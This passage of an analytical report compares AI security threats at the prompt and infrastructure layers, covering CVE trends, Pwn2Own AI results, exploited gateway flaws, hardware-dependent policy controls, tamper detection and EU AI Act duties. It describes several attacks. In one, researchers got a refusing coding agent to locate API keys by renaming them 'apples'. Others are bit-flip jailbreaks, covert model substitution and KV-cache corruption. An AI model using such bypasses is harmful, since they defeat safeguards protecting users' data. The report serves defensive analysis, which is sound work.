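The approximate numbers follow from the growth rates and forecasts Trend Micro gives for those categories. They imply that GPU flaws' share of the year's AI-related CVEs fell from about 47% to about 43%. The number of GPU flaws grew only a little faster than the number of CVEs for all software, which rose by 17.9%.

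The longer history is also evidence against the claim. According to Trend Micro, GPU and hardware flaws dominated from 2018 to 2020. Machine-learning frameworks came next, and since 2024 the focus has been on tools for language models, although GPUs still had more flaws in 2025. The company concludes that vulnerabilities are shifting from infrastructure to the application layer.

That conclusion depends on what counts as infrastructure. Trend Micro puts the inference server vLLM in the same category as the agent-building tool Langflow. If serving software counts as infrastructure, some of the fastest growth was in infrastructure. The count therefore gives little support to the claim that the attack surface has moved towards GPUs and drivers, but it is compatible with a move towards the servers just beneath the product.

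The count has other weaknesses. Many of the GPU flaws are in graphics drivers and would exist even if nobody ran AI on the cards. The categories overlap, so their sum of 8,204 counts many flaws more than once. One company's audit can also distort a year's total, which jumped from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021 mainly because Google audited its own TensorFlow framework.

The numbers are also weak evidence about danger. Only 18% of the GPU flaws were of high or critical severity, compared with 45.1% for language-model tools. But 2,829 of the 6,086 flaws have no severity score, so missing scores may explain part of the difference.

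Prompt injection seldom receives a CVE number, which is the most serious problem with using CVE counts to compare it with driver bugs. If most driver bugs do receive a number, they will dominate the count regardless of where researchers spend their time.

Conference programmes would be a better guide if someone counted the talks on each layer over several years. Individual examples are mixed. Three research groups published Rowhammer attacks on GPUs in 2026, and nobody had demonstrated one on a separate graphics card before 2025. *Breaking AI Inference Systems* (Ventuzelo, 2025), presented at Black Hat Europe, described flaws in Ollama and Triton. But the three talks from Black Hat in Las Vegas covered in SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025) were mostly about agents, coding assistants and injected text.

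### Pwn2Own and its rules

The hacking contest Pwn2Own offers clearer evidence of growing interest. The Zero Day Initiative, a Trend Micro programme that buys flaws from researchers, runs the contest. Contestants win money for breaking into up-to-date products with zero-days (flaws that have no patch yet).

Pwn2Own had no AI category until May 2025. That year's six AI targets included Triton, Ollama and NVIDIA's Container Toolkit. Trend Micro's *Pwn2Own Berlin Zero Days nicht nur für KI* counts 12 attempts on four of the six. According to Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025), one team needed a chain of four flaws for the first full win against Triton. The organisers split AI into four categories for May 2026. *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026), from Trend Micro's TrendAI brand, reports that contestants attempted 10 of that year's 13 AI targets.

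*Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) lists each prize in its daily results, so readers can work out the total awarded for each kind of target.

| Targets at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 | Prizes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI databases, inference software, gateways and NVIDIA products | $291,250 | 23% |
| AI coding agents and assistants | $205,000 | 16% |
| Operating systems, browsers, hypervisors and office servers | $792,000 | 61% |

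These prizes total $1,288,250, which is $10,000 less than the total Childs gives for the event. Attacks on AI products earned well over a third of the money in a contest that had not included them two years earlier. But the largest awards still went to attacks on conventional targets. Childs reports that taking over Microsoft's Exchange mail server earned $200,000, while the most anyone earned from a single AI target was $50,000, for the Container Toolkit.

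The organisers brought AI infrastructure back for the October contest in Ireland, citing the community's "enthusiasm" in Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026*. Contestants disclosed 98 zero-days and won $1,262,000, according to Gibson (2026), in *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own*. Phones were still the main target, and exploits of one model, the Google Pixel 10, earned 44% of the money, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*.

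Pwn2Own cannot show that researchers prefer infrastructure to prompts, because its rules favour infrastructure. *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin and Introducing an AI Category* (Childs, 2025) says that contestants must run their own code to win and that the category goes "well beyond just prompt injections". The 2026 rules for coding agents excluded jailbreaks and prompt outputs that don't cross a security boundary, according to *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026).

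Those rules still allowed attacks that start with text. A contestant had to attack the coding agent through a web page, code repository or file that the contestant controlled, so some of the $205,000 for coding agents may have gone to attacks that began at the application layer and ended with code running on the machine. The organisers will not publish the details until the vendors have had time to fix the flaws.

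Research on AI infrastructure has increased, but we don't know whether it has increased faster than research on prompts, because the available counts leave out most prompt attacks.

### Why researchers study infrastructure

GPUs are expensive, so providers share them among tenants. This gives one tenant a chance to attack another, which makes the isolation between them attractive to study. But Trail of Bits thought such sharing was rare in the large clouds, and no published Rowhammer attack has worked on the data-centre GPUs that run most large models.

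AI systems also keep valuable things close together, above all the keys in a gateway, which Wiz calls "credential concentration". But the intruders seen so far have mostly mined cryptocurrency, which they could do on any fast machine. Password stores and cloud administrators' accounts also concentrated credentials long before language models existed.

Another attraction is that the code is young. Ventuzelo's team chose Triton partly because it was new and changing fast, accepted model files from strangers and took requests over a network. The team chose Ollama for more practical reasons. They already knew its code, had found flaws in it before and could easily run and test it on their own machines. Between October 2024 and February 2025 they found seven vulnerabilities, including ways to crash the server and steal a token.

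Those practical reasons call for caution in reading the results. Researchers find more flaws in software they can download and test at home, which is not always the software whose failure would do the most harm. New code also matures, and TrendAI describes ChromaDB as generally well hardened, although one team still broke into it at Pwn2Own. Frequent updates can make a program a worse contest target, because a contestant may spend weeks on an attack that fails against the latest version.

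NVIDIA made another part of the stack easier to study when it published the source code of its Linux kernel driver in 2022. The code helped GPUBreach, which depended on knowing how the driver places page tables and handles messages from the GPU. Publishing the code did not cause the length checks to be missing, but it made the omissions easier to find, for NVIDIA's customers as well as attackers. Much of NVIDIA's other software is still closed.

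Infrastructure flaws also suit the way security researchers work. A missing length check causes much the same failure on every machine with the same driver, so another researcher can reproduce the attack. The vendor can fix it, and the discoverer gets a CVE number and perhaps a prize. A jailbreak may stop working from one day to the next because the provider has changed the model without announcing it.

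This helps to explain what researchers publish but doesn't make infrastructure flaws more dangerous. Attacks through text also earn rewards. Microsoft paid a bounty to the security company Zenity, whose researchers had sent emails that made an AI customer-service agent hand over records. In 2026, Pwn2Own Berlin offered an extra $50,000 to contestants who broke into an Office application and also made Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data or take an action.

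### AI tools that find flaws

The newest reason is that AI helps researchers find flaws in bulk. TrendAI's writer took part in the private sessions at Pwn2Own Berlin where contestants explained their attacks to the organisers. All the teams there had used language models, nearly all to write the required report, many to look for flaws, and some to hide an attack from security software. None said they had used Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities.

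According to TrendAI, coding agents look for flaws by searching files for particular words, running short scripts and downloading related material. They don't use more sophisticated program analysis, such as solving equations to find an input that reaches a given line of code. Contestants reported many false alarms. But an agent can read a large program much faster than a person can, so it can be useful even if a researcher discards most of its suggestions. TrendAI's writer came close to producing working attacks this way before the model refused to continue.

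The number of entries suggests that finding flaws has become easier. Berlin received a record number, and the organisers set a limit of 80 for Ireland. They also required contestants to have earned at least $15,000 from the programme, except for up to ten newcomers. Childs attributes the new rules to the large number of registrations in Berlin, but does not say how many of those were due to AI.

Several Berlin teams also found the same flaws. Teams found similar weaknesses in both OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and Anthropic's Claude Code, and some earned less because another team or the vendor had already found the same flaw. TrendAI suspects that coding tools are producing similar code in unrelated projects, which would make one discovery useful against many of them.

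None of this is specific to AI infrastructure, since the same tools can search a printer's software or a web browser for flaws. They work best with access to source code, and most serving software is open source, so it may get disproportionate scrutiny. The tools also make CVE counts harder to compare over time. If a tool helps researchers find twice as many flaws in the same program, the count doubles even though the program's attack surface hasn't changed.

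### What attackers exploit

CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities is the best public record of which published flaws attackers have used, and AI software began to appear there regularly during 2026. Paganini reported the first of three LiteLLM flaws in May, and Help Net Security reported the second in June. In August CISA listed the flaw in Ray and one in Langflow. According to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026), the Langflow flaw could let attackers run code without logging in.

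On 2 September, CISA added seven more flaws at once. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists LiteLLM, Kestra and Starlette among the affected products. The news site Forkast classes three of the seven as AI infrastructure flaws and says this is the first batch in which such flaws made up nearly half.

Seven is a small number to base a trend on, and the label fits some of them only loosely. Starlette is a general web framework that vLLM and LiteLLM happen to use, and Kestra schedules many kinds of work. The other products in the batch included SonicWall's remote-access equipment and a telephone system. The catalogue also records only that attackers have used a flaw, not how often.

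Even so, the entries are better evidence than a CVE count, because each one requires evidence of real exploitation. They confirm that attackers now use flaws in model gateways, schedulers and agent tools, which are at the top of the infrastructure layer, close to the internet. There is much less evidence of attacks lower down. The main case is NHN Cloud's account of its driver breach, and GPU Rowhammer is still a laboratory technique.

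CISA's catalogue usually can't include an attack made through a prompt, because it lists only flaws with CVE numbers. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security risks, has a broader collection of incidents. In August 2026 it published a new edition of its ten main risks for applications built on language models. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For this one, according to ReversingLabs, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI, and sorted 6,639 of them by type.

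Practitioners voted prompt injection the greatest risk for the third edition in a row of the OWASP LLM Top 10. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten based on incidents alone. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter, so prompt injection stayed first.

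OWASP argues that the gap exists because companies put so much effort into stopping prompt injection that few clean examples reach public databases. This may be true, but a low count is just as consistent with few serious attacks. Figures on blocked attempts would help to distinguish the two explanations. Poor recording could also explain the gap, since vulnerability databases were designed for software bugs and many victims would have no reason to report an odd answer from a chatbot.

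The incidents therefore don't show that attackers have abandoned prompt attacks for infrastructure attacks. Many come from vulnerability databases, so they may be flaws that somebody reported, with no attacker involved. Wiz's decoys attracted both kinds of attack.

### Prompts or infrastructure as the priority

Two researchers at Wiz, Hillai Ben Sasson and Dan Segev, spent two years attacking the systems that train, run and host AI. They expected to find vulnerabilities but were surprised to break into nearly every major platform they tried. In Dark Reading's *Lessons From AI Hacking* (2026), Segev concludes that security teams should focus on this infrastructure rather than on prompt injection.

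Schramm, who advises public-sector partners at Google Cloud, makes a similar argument in a talk for the SANS Institute, a security-training organisation. He describes the security community as "hyper-focused" on threats such as prompt injection, and says the most critical vulnerabilities in real deployments are often in the architecture around the model. One of his examples is service accounts with far more rights than they need. He also includes servers too small for their workload and network rules so strict that the application stops working, which are damaging mistakes but don't involve an attacker.

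The British and OWASP positions start from what engineers can fix. David C, writing for the National Cyber Security Centre, describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer rights can trick into using its rights for them. Developers can usually fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but David C argues that they can't fully fix it in a language model.

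One of the Black Hat talks shows why filters are a weak defense. Zenity's researchers asked Cursor, a coding agent, to find the API keys in a collection of code, and it refused. They then asked it to find "apples", which they defined as any text starting with the same characters as a common type of login token, and it complied. Blocking the word "apples" would not help, because an attacker could use any other word.

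David C also compares prompt injection to SQL injection, which attackers used most around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites. Safer defaults made that attack rare only after about a decade of break-ins. He warns that a similar wave of break-ins may follow as companies put language models into most of their applications. His forecast rests on this analogy and may be optimistic, since SQL injection had a complete fix.

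The OWASP and David C rankings are not independent, since his post cites OWASP's earlier ranking of prompt injection as the top risk. They also contradict Wiz less directly than it may seem. OWASP ranks risks to applications, which exclude GPU drivers, and David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, not with container escape. Of these sources, only Wiz and Schramm compare the two layers. Wiz has more evidence than Schramm, but it sells protection for cloud infrastructure and chose to test infrastructure.

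The disagreement would be easier to settle if anyone had published how likely each kind of attack is and how much damage it does, but nobody seems to have good figures. As an invented example, suppose a provider with 1,000 customers expects 20 prompt injections a year, each exposing one customer's data, and a 2% yearly chance that a driver flaw exposes everyone's. Both risks come to an average of 20 exposed customers a year, since 1,000 × 0.02 = 20. If the chance of the driver attack were 1%, prompt injection would be the greater risk, and if it were 4%, the driver attack would be.

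The right priority also differs between organisations. A GPU cloud that lets strangers run containers has good reason to follow Wiz's advice. A company that uses a model through an API can't patch the provider's drivers, but it can decide whether its chatbot can access customers' records. Advice to worry less about prompts would distract that company from the part of the system it controls.

The two sides mostly agree on what to build. One way to follow David C's advice on limiting a model's actions is to reduce its rights to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, so that a stranger's email can't trigger a privileged tool. OWASP tells designers to assume that an attacker will get past the model's instructions. Wiz applies the same reasoning at a lower layer, where it advises assuming that containers will fail.

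### The case for calling it ordinary cloud security

A more sceptical view is that neither camp has found anything new. Wiz's *AI Security* itself places most of the real risk in the "plumbing": accounts with too many rights, notebooks open to the public, weak checks on API users and badly configured storage. Cloud customers had all these problems before they used language models. If the sceptics are right, calling these problems AI security may lead a company to buy a new product or write a new policy instead of installing the updates it needs.

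The types of flaw support this view. Trend Micro found a recorded type for 664 of its AI-related CVEs. The most common, with 62 cases, was cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script in a web page for other people's browsers to run. Code injection followed with 45 and unsafe deserialisation with 38. The ten most common types account for nearly half of the 664, and all ten are familiar from ordinary software. But the 664 are only 11% of the survey and may not be typical of the rest.

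The exploited flaws fit the pattern too, including the SQL injection in LiteLLM. Zenity's Michael Bargury said at Black Hat, "It's the '90s all over again." A hypervisor flaw is as useful against a bank as against an AI company. At Pwn2Own Berlin, a contestant won $200,000 for breaking out of VMware's ESXi hypervisor and running code in another tenant's virtual machine. ESXi is not an AI product and was not in an AI category, but a GPU cloud that relied on it to separate tenants would have been exposed.

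This view is right about most of the remedies for the attacks seen so far. It describes the whole attack surface less well, because shared prompt caches and containers with direct access to a GPU driver have no close equivalent on an ordinary web server. A company that only extended its existing cloud checks to its AI servers could miss both.

The label "AI" also affects who takes responsibility for security. If a company's AI team deals only with models and its cloud team regards the inference server as an AI product, neither may patch it. Calling the problem ordinary cloud security helps if the company then assigns it to people who know how to fix it, but they still need to know how a machine that serves a model differs from other servers.

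### Growth where text meets software

The attack surface has grown more than it has moved, since older kinds of attack have not declined as new ones have appeared. Flaws in GPUs, frameworks and serving all increased between 2024 and 2025, and among Trend Micro's categories only data pipelines had fewer. Every application that lets a model read outside text gives attackers another place to try prompt injection.

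Trend Micro's count grew fastest for agents and MCP servers, which connect a model's text to other software. The company forecast that in 2026 CVEs in MCP servers would rise by 89% to 195%, and those in GPUs and hardware by 10% to 43%. More than 60% of the MCP flaws let an attacker inject commands or code. MCP's growth starts from a low base, with almost no recorded flaws before 2025, but the figures fit what contestants found in Berlin.

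TrendAI traces the weaknesses in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor to the tools beneath them. Over the years, developers gave these tools many powers for their own convenience, and an agent that reads a stranger's code can now use them. The agents also ask users to approve risks they may not be able to judge. Neither a prompt filter nor a driver update covers all of such an attack.

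## What application-layer policies assume about the machines below

Organisations write several controls into application-layer policies, including prompt filters, lists of forbidden uses, human review of a model's answers, and tests that a model must pass before anyone may use it. Published policies describe these controls in detail but cover the machines that run them only briefly.

### What the policies require

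Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits inputs to its products, including a hospital that builds a chatbot on Claude. It prohibits uses such as fraud and disinformation, and says that safeguards may block some outputs. A "qualified person must meaningfully review" the model's medical advice before a patient receives it, and must have the authority to change it. The policy mentions firmware only in a ban on using Claude to build hidden remote-access tools.

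Under the UK Department for Education's *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards updated in January 2026, products that pupils use must filter content throughout a conversation and across languages, images and common misspellings. Products must also record prompts and answers, alert a supervisor when a pupil tries to reach harmful material, and allow different permissions for different users. Suppliers must test new versions before release and disclose where they process data. The standards cover the machines themselves only in general terms. Suppliers should install updates promptly, prevent unauthorised changes to the product and meet a separate set of cyber security standards for schools.

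*AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026), from the nonprofit Kansas Health Institute, requires hospitals to validate high-risk tools, such as those that support diagnosis, as part of the approval process before deployment. A licensed clinician must also review every output. The template deals with the machines mainly through contracts. A vendor that handles patients' data has to report breaches within 24 hours, allow hospital audits of its data handling, and encrypt the data "at rest and in transit". That wording leaves out data in use, which only confidential computing would encrypt.

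Hospitals' own rules have a similar emphasis. Mount Sinai Health System's *MSHS AI Implementation and Use Policy* (2025) requires that staff be able to override an AI tool's decisions, and requires them to review "models, inputs, and outputs" for errors. A clinician can check an input or an output, but not the copy of a model on a rented GPU. UCI Health, a Californian hospital system, forbids staff to enter patient data into external or consumer AI tools, and doesn't treat a claim of compliance with HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, as approval to use a tool.

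### The dependency argument

Davies (2025), in *GPU Hosting, LLMs, and the Unseen Backdoor*, complains that companies obsess over prompt injections and jailbreaks while the real threat is insecure GPU hosting. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) applies the same thought to governance. It argues that without verification at the hardware level, software safeguards and institutional oversight rest on an "unverifiable foundation". The reasoning behind both has four premises:

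1. Application-layer controls work only if the code and data they rely on are intact.
2. People whom the policy does not address, such as co-tenants, suppliers and operators, can alter or read that code and data.
3. The application cannot reliably notice when they do.
4. No other rule covers the gap.

If all four are true, an application-layer policy gives less assurance than it appears to.

Neither source gives much support for the premises. Davies wrote an opinion piece, and concedes in it that such attacks had so far come mostly from academics. *The Open-Weight Paradox* uses the argument to support FlexHEG, a proposal to build AI chips with a tamper-proof enclosure and a processor that enforces rules on the chips' use. Older chips would still run for years with limited guarantees or none.

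### Which controls need an intact machine

Filters, permission checks and logs are programs, so anyone who can change the programs can defeat them. The refusals that a developer trains into a model are also controls, and they exist only as weights. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which flipping as few as 5 to 25 bits jailbroke a language model. An approval test has the same weakness, because its result applies to the model that the tester ran and may not hold if someone later changes the copy on the server.

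Other controls depend much less on the machine. A clinician who reviews an answer relies on medical knowledge that no attacker can edit. An even better example is Anthropic's policy for models that operate dangerous equipment, which requires limits on speed, force or dose to come from the equipment itself or from a controller "independent of model output". If an attacker corrupted the model and made it request a lethal dose, a drug pump that followed this rule would not deliver it unless the attacker had also reached the pump's controller.

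A co-tenant who reads a prompt from GPU memory doesn't change any filter or weight, so the premise has to cover secrecy as well as integrity. A control that protects one may not protect the other.

Some controls are unreliable even when the hardware is secure. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) reviews policies that treat system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, as governance tools. Such policies often assume that these instructions give stable control over the model's behaviour, but the technical evidence doesn't consistently support this.

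### Who can interfere

The operator of a machine already has root access and needs no exploit. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that a provider could save money by quietly sending some requests to a cheaper model while charging for the advertised one. *KBF* (2026), which presents a test for swapped models, cites a study that found some unofficial resellers of API access made deceptive claims about models.

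Co-tenants have a harder task because they need a flaw in the hardware or in the software that separates tenants. Rowhammer has so far worked for them only in laboratories, but NHN Cloud's account of its breach suggests that attackers have found other flaws in GPU drivers. Attackers can also get in through software suppliers, as the malicious versions of LiteLLM showed.

Policies do address some of these people. KHI's sample contract requires a vendor to announce material changes to its AI systems or security before making them, and Anthropic forbids unauthorised resale of access to Claude. But a hospital has no agreement with a stranger who rents the other half of the same GPU, and can only require the cloud provider to keep them apart. Where a contract exists, it gives the hospital a claim against a dishonest vendor but doesn't make the dishonesty any harder to carry out.

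### How a deployer could notice tampering

Regular questions with known answers can easily miss a fault that affects only a few requests. When the first of the 2025 infrastructure bugs at Anthropic appeared, it misdirected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If a fault affects a share *q* of requests, and *n* test requests reach the servers independently, the chance that at least one test meets the fault is:

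1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

When the bug affected 0.8% of requests, a tester would have needed to send 373 requests for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. In the worst hour, when it affected 16% of requests, the tester would have needed only 18. These are minimums because an affected answer might still be correct. Follow-up messages also tended to go to the same server, so someone who asked all the questions in one conversation could have missed the bug. Anthropic investigated after users complained, and then said it would run its quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

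A customer can also test for a swapped model. *KBF* uses questions near the limit of what the genuine model knows, because most models can answer easier questions and the genuine model answers harder ones inconsistently. The method caught all 155 substitutions that the paper classed as economically relevant, and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. With so few comparisons, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17% (the 95% upper confidence limit). The tester also needs a service known to run the genuine model for comparison, which a customer who distrusts the original provider doesn't have.

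Detecting a provider that swaps the model on only some requests is harder, because honest providers also change how their models answer, for example by adjusting the randomness of word choice or adding a default system prompt. *API-TAIL* relies on the fact that honest changes mostly shift all the answers together, whereas a partial swap adds individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to give.

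These methods are meant to detect a different model, so a model with one altered weight might pass. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) also warns that tests based only on outputs are often not robust against realistic substitution. Many alternatives need access that customers of a hosted service don't have.

Whoever runs the inference server can inspect the model's internal values. LM-Fix runs a fixed test text of about 200 tokens through the model and compares the last layer's output with a stored reference. In Tahmasivand and colleagues' experiments, this detected more than 94% of single-bit flips and nearly all multiple flips, and increased running time by 1% to 7.7%. The check can run after the model has written an answer but before the user receives it, so the server can withhold output from a damaged model. LM-Fix can then repair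 the affected weights using a small amount of extra stored data, over 100 times faster than reloading the whole model.

The researchers suggested that less frequent checks would also be safe, because inducing an effective flip in GPU memory took about 30 hours of hammering per bank. That was reasonable given the evidence in 2025, but GPUThor has since cut the time for a complete page-table attack to about a minute, so an attacker could now easily finish between hourly checks.

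A test text also has its own entries in the KV cache, so it won't reveal damage to anyone else's entries. In *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) used software to flip one bit at a time in cached blocks that hold a system prompt shared by many requests. They ran 2,400 trials. For 13 of the 16 bit positions, fewer than 1% of flips produced gibberish. Many of the other answers changed but stayed coherent. One answer that had suggested labelling an atom "Helium" suggested "Oxygen" after a flip.

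The effect did not fade over 24,000 later requests, and would last as long as the block stayed in the cache. Yamamoto and Matsuura propose calculating a checksum for each shared block and comparing it before every batch, which catches any single flipped bit with negligible overhead. They assumed that an attacker could choose which bit to flip, but nobody has yet used Rowhammer to hit a specific shared block.

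*SILK* (2026) stores the checks in some of the weights' least important bits. Careless placement can damage a model. In TinyLlama, a small language model, using fixed positions increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 29.5%. Choosing the positions more carefully reduced the increase to 0.45%, and adjusting later weights to compensate reduced it to 0.07%.

Operators can also find some signs of an attack in the hardware. According to OSG (2026), NVIDIA's guidance on GPUThor recommends watching for unexpected GPU resets and the replacement of damaged memory rows, as well as ECC errors. But the error counters would record a wrongly repaired triple bit flip as a successful correction, and they record no errors when ECC is off. Davies adds that GPU clouds rarely give tenants readings from the hardware, so a hospital would probably have to ask its provider for them.

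All these methods check for changes, so none would reveal a co-tenant who only reads data. An attacker with root could also falsify the counters or supply the expected test results, so a reliable check has to run at least partly on another machine. The claim that an application can't notice an attack is therefore about right for data theft but too strong when the attacker alters the model.

### Whether another rule covers the gap

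A policy can be useful even if it depends on the security of the machines below it. A hospital's rule about who can open patients' records, for example, depends on an intact operating system. The hospital has a separate policy for securing its computers, and the two work together.

AI policies can also rely on companion documents. KHI's template refers hospitals to their information security policy and to NIST's standards, and the education standards point to the cyber security rules for schools. Someone may therefore be responsible for GPUs even if the AI policy doesn't mention them.

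If a hospital wrote its general security policy for computers in its own building, it would need to check whether the policy also covers a GPU that it can't inspect or patch in someone else's data centre. Some laws and standards do apply to the hardware, so Davies's 2025 description of GPU hosting as having "no standard, no baseline" is open to dispute.

### A hospital chatbot on a shared GPU

A hypothetical hospital has a chatbot that helps clinicians summarise records and answer patients' questions. The hospital rents a time-sliced share of an RTX A6000 GPU with ECC off, a setup researchers have shown to be vulnerable. The chatbot, its permission checks and its logging run on the rented machine's CPU. Its input and output filters are small models that run on the GPU. The patients' records stay in the hospital's own database, and a rule requires the data to remain in the country.

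The table considers three compromises separately, although an attacker who achieved one might well go on to another.

| Control | A co-tenant reads GPU memory | A co-tenant alters library code on the GPU | An attacker gains root on the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Works, but the co-tenant can read the prompts | Unreliable, because it uses the altered library | Fails, because the attacker can switch it off |
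| Output filter | Works, but the co-tenant can read answers before it removes anything | Unreliable, for the same reason | Fails, for the same reason |
| User permissions | Work for the chatbot's users, but don't restrain the co-tenant | Survive, because they run on the ordinary processor | Fail on this machine, though the database can still limit what it sends |
| Logs | Accurate, but with no trace of the reading | Survive, and record bad answers without their cause | Fail, except for copies already stored elsewhere |
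| Evaluation certificate | Still valid, because the model is unchanged | Describes a system that is no longer running | No longer reliable, because the attacker can replace the model |
| Data-location rule | The original data stays, but the co-tenant can send a copy abroad | Survives, because no data moves | Fails, because the attacker can send data anywhere |

When the co-tenant only reads, all the controls except the data-location rule still work as designed. An auditor who tested the filters, permissions and logs would find nothing wrong while patients' details were leaking. Trail of Bits found this kind of leak across container boundaries on other makers' GPUs, so running the chatbot in a separate container might not have helped.

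The entries for altered library code are less certain. Lin and colleagues ruined image-recognition models this way, and a text filter that relied on the same calculations would probably be affected too. A filter that only looked for forbidden words could run on the ordinary processor and keep working.

Much of the table depends on where the hospital runs each control. If it moved the filters, permission checks and logs to its own server, they would keep working even if an attacker had root on the rented machine. That attacker could still read every prompt sent to the machine and return false answers. The output filter would block forbidden content but couldn't detect a dose that was plausible but wrong. Renting the whole machine would cost more, but it would remove the co-tenant and therefore two of the three compromises.

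Root access is especially damaging because it defeats several controls at once. In another invented example, two filters each miss 10% of harmful answers. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same answer 1% of the time. Now add a 1% chance that an attacker has switched both off:

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 2%

The chance of a miss has doubled. With three such filters it would rise from 0.1% to about 1.1%, or elevenfold. If all the layers of protection run on the same machine, the relative increase in the chance of a miss is larger for a policy that relies on more layers.

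The table leaves out human review because it happens away from the machine. A clinician reviewing a chatbot's answers would notice gibberish at once, though advice that is plausible but wrong is harder to catch, especially after seeing hundreds of good answers from the same chatbot.

### Harms that no hardware protection prevents

The main reply to the dependency argument is that much of what application-layer policies cover is misuse by people with legitimate access, which involves no attack on a machine. Anthropic's bans on scams, stalking and disinformation, for example, apply to customers who are using the product's normal functions. Encrypting the GPU's memory would not reveal or deter any of them, and even a perfectly protected GPU would still process their requests.

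A model can also give bad advice without being attacked. KHI asks hospitals to find out whether a vendor has tested a tool on rural patients, since a model may perform worse for people unlike those in its training data. Attestation could confirm that the hospital is running the approved model, but it wouldn't fix this weakness. When a nurse pastes a patient's notes into a consumer chatbot, the data leaves the hospital's control, however well the chatbot's owner secures its servers. UCI Health's rule directly addresses this risk.

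Overreliance and emotional dependence have even less to do with the hardware, since both can occur on a machine that nobody has tampered with. The Department for Education wants products for pupils to start with hints and to show a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt. Suppliers have to report how often pupils hand their thinking over to the system. The standards also try to prevent emotional dependence, and they rule out phrases such as "You can trust me".

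The reply shows that hardware security can't replace application-layer policy, but it doesn't refute the dependency argument, which is only that the policy gives less assurance than it seems to. The reply is more relevant to setting priorities, since a school that buys a tutoring product through an API controls its own rules but not the GPU. A hospital that rents a shared GPU has to deal with both layers. Overreliance makes the hardware problem worse, because staff who have stopped questioning the chatbot are less likely to notice when someone has tampered with it.

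## Laws, standards and contracts that reach the hardware

The dependency argument is weaker wherever another rule already requires someone to secure the machines. Several laws do, but each protects only particular things. For example, a rule that protects a model's weights from theft may not stop another customer on the same machine from reading a hospital's prompts.

### Two security duties in the EU AI Act

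The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places separate security duties on two groups of providers, the companies that develop AI systems or models and put them on the market. Article 15 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as tools that rank job applicants or form part of a medical device. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. These are the most capable models, and the Act presumes they include any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations.

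*Article 15* of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. An attacker who alters a weight in GPU memory does this. But the article's examples are mostly attacks on the model itself, such as tampering with training data or designing inputs that cause mistakes. Infrastructure is mentioned only in a recital, an explanatory passage that is not binding on its own. Under the recital, as reproduced on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, providers should take account of "the underlying ICT infrastructure" as appropriate.

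Article 15 also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to faults in the system or its environment, which could support requiring error-correcting memory (ECC). The article is less useful against a co-tenant who reads prompts without changing anything, because it mentions confidentiality attacks only in a list of AI-specific vulnerabilities, and a leak from GPU memory is not specific to AI.

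*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* finds shortcomings in both articles and argues that the articles require resilience against disruptions of performance. On that reading, Article 15 would cover an attack like JITterFlip, which can make a model about 100 times slower without changing its answers.

Article 15 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital could therefore use an older tool for years without Article 15 requiring anyone to secure the GPU.

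Article 55 requires providers to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model "and the physical infrastructure of the model", in the wording given by activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. A recital, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's site, mentions securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets, and controlling physical access. The Article 55 duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The law firm Cooley confirms in *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* that the Omnibus did not change either date.

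Article 55 is meant to prevent very large-scale harm. It binds the company that provides the model, but not a hospital or GPU cloud that only runs a copy.

### What the Code of Practice requires

The EU AI Act's requirement for "adequate" cybersecurity is vague, so a code of practice spells out what it means. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can sign the code or show in some other way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it in 2025.

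An appendix to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists security measures, many of them for weights that the developer has not published. Signatories agree to:

- keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights
- encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only into memory that doesn't keep data permanently
- use confidential computing with attestation, "as appropriate", while the weights are in use
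- restrict access to data centres and inspect them for unauthorised people and devices
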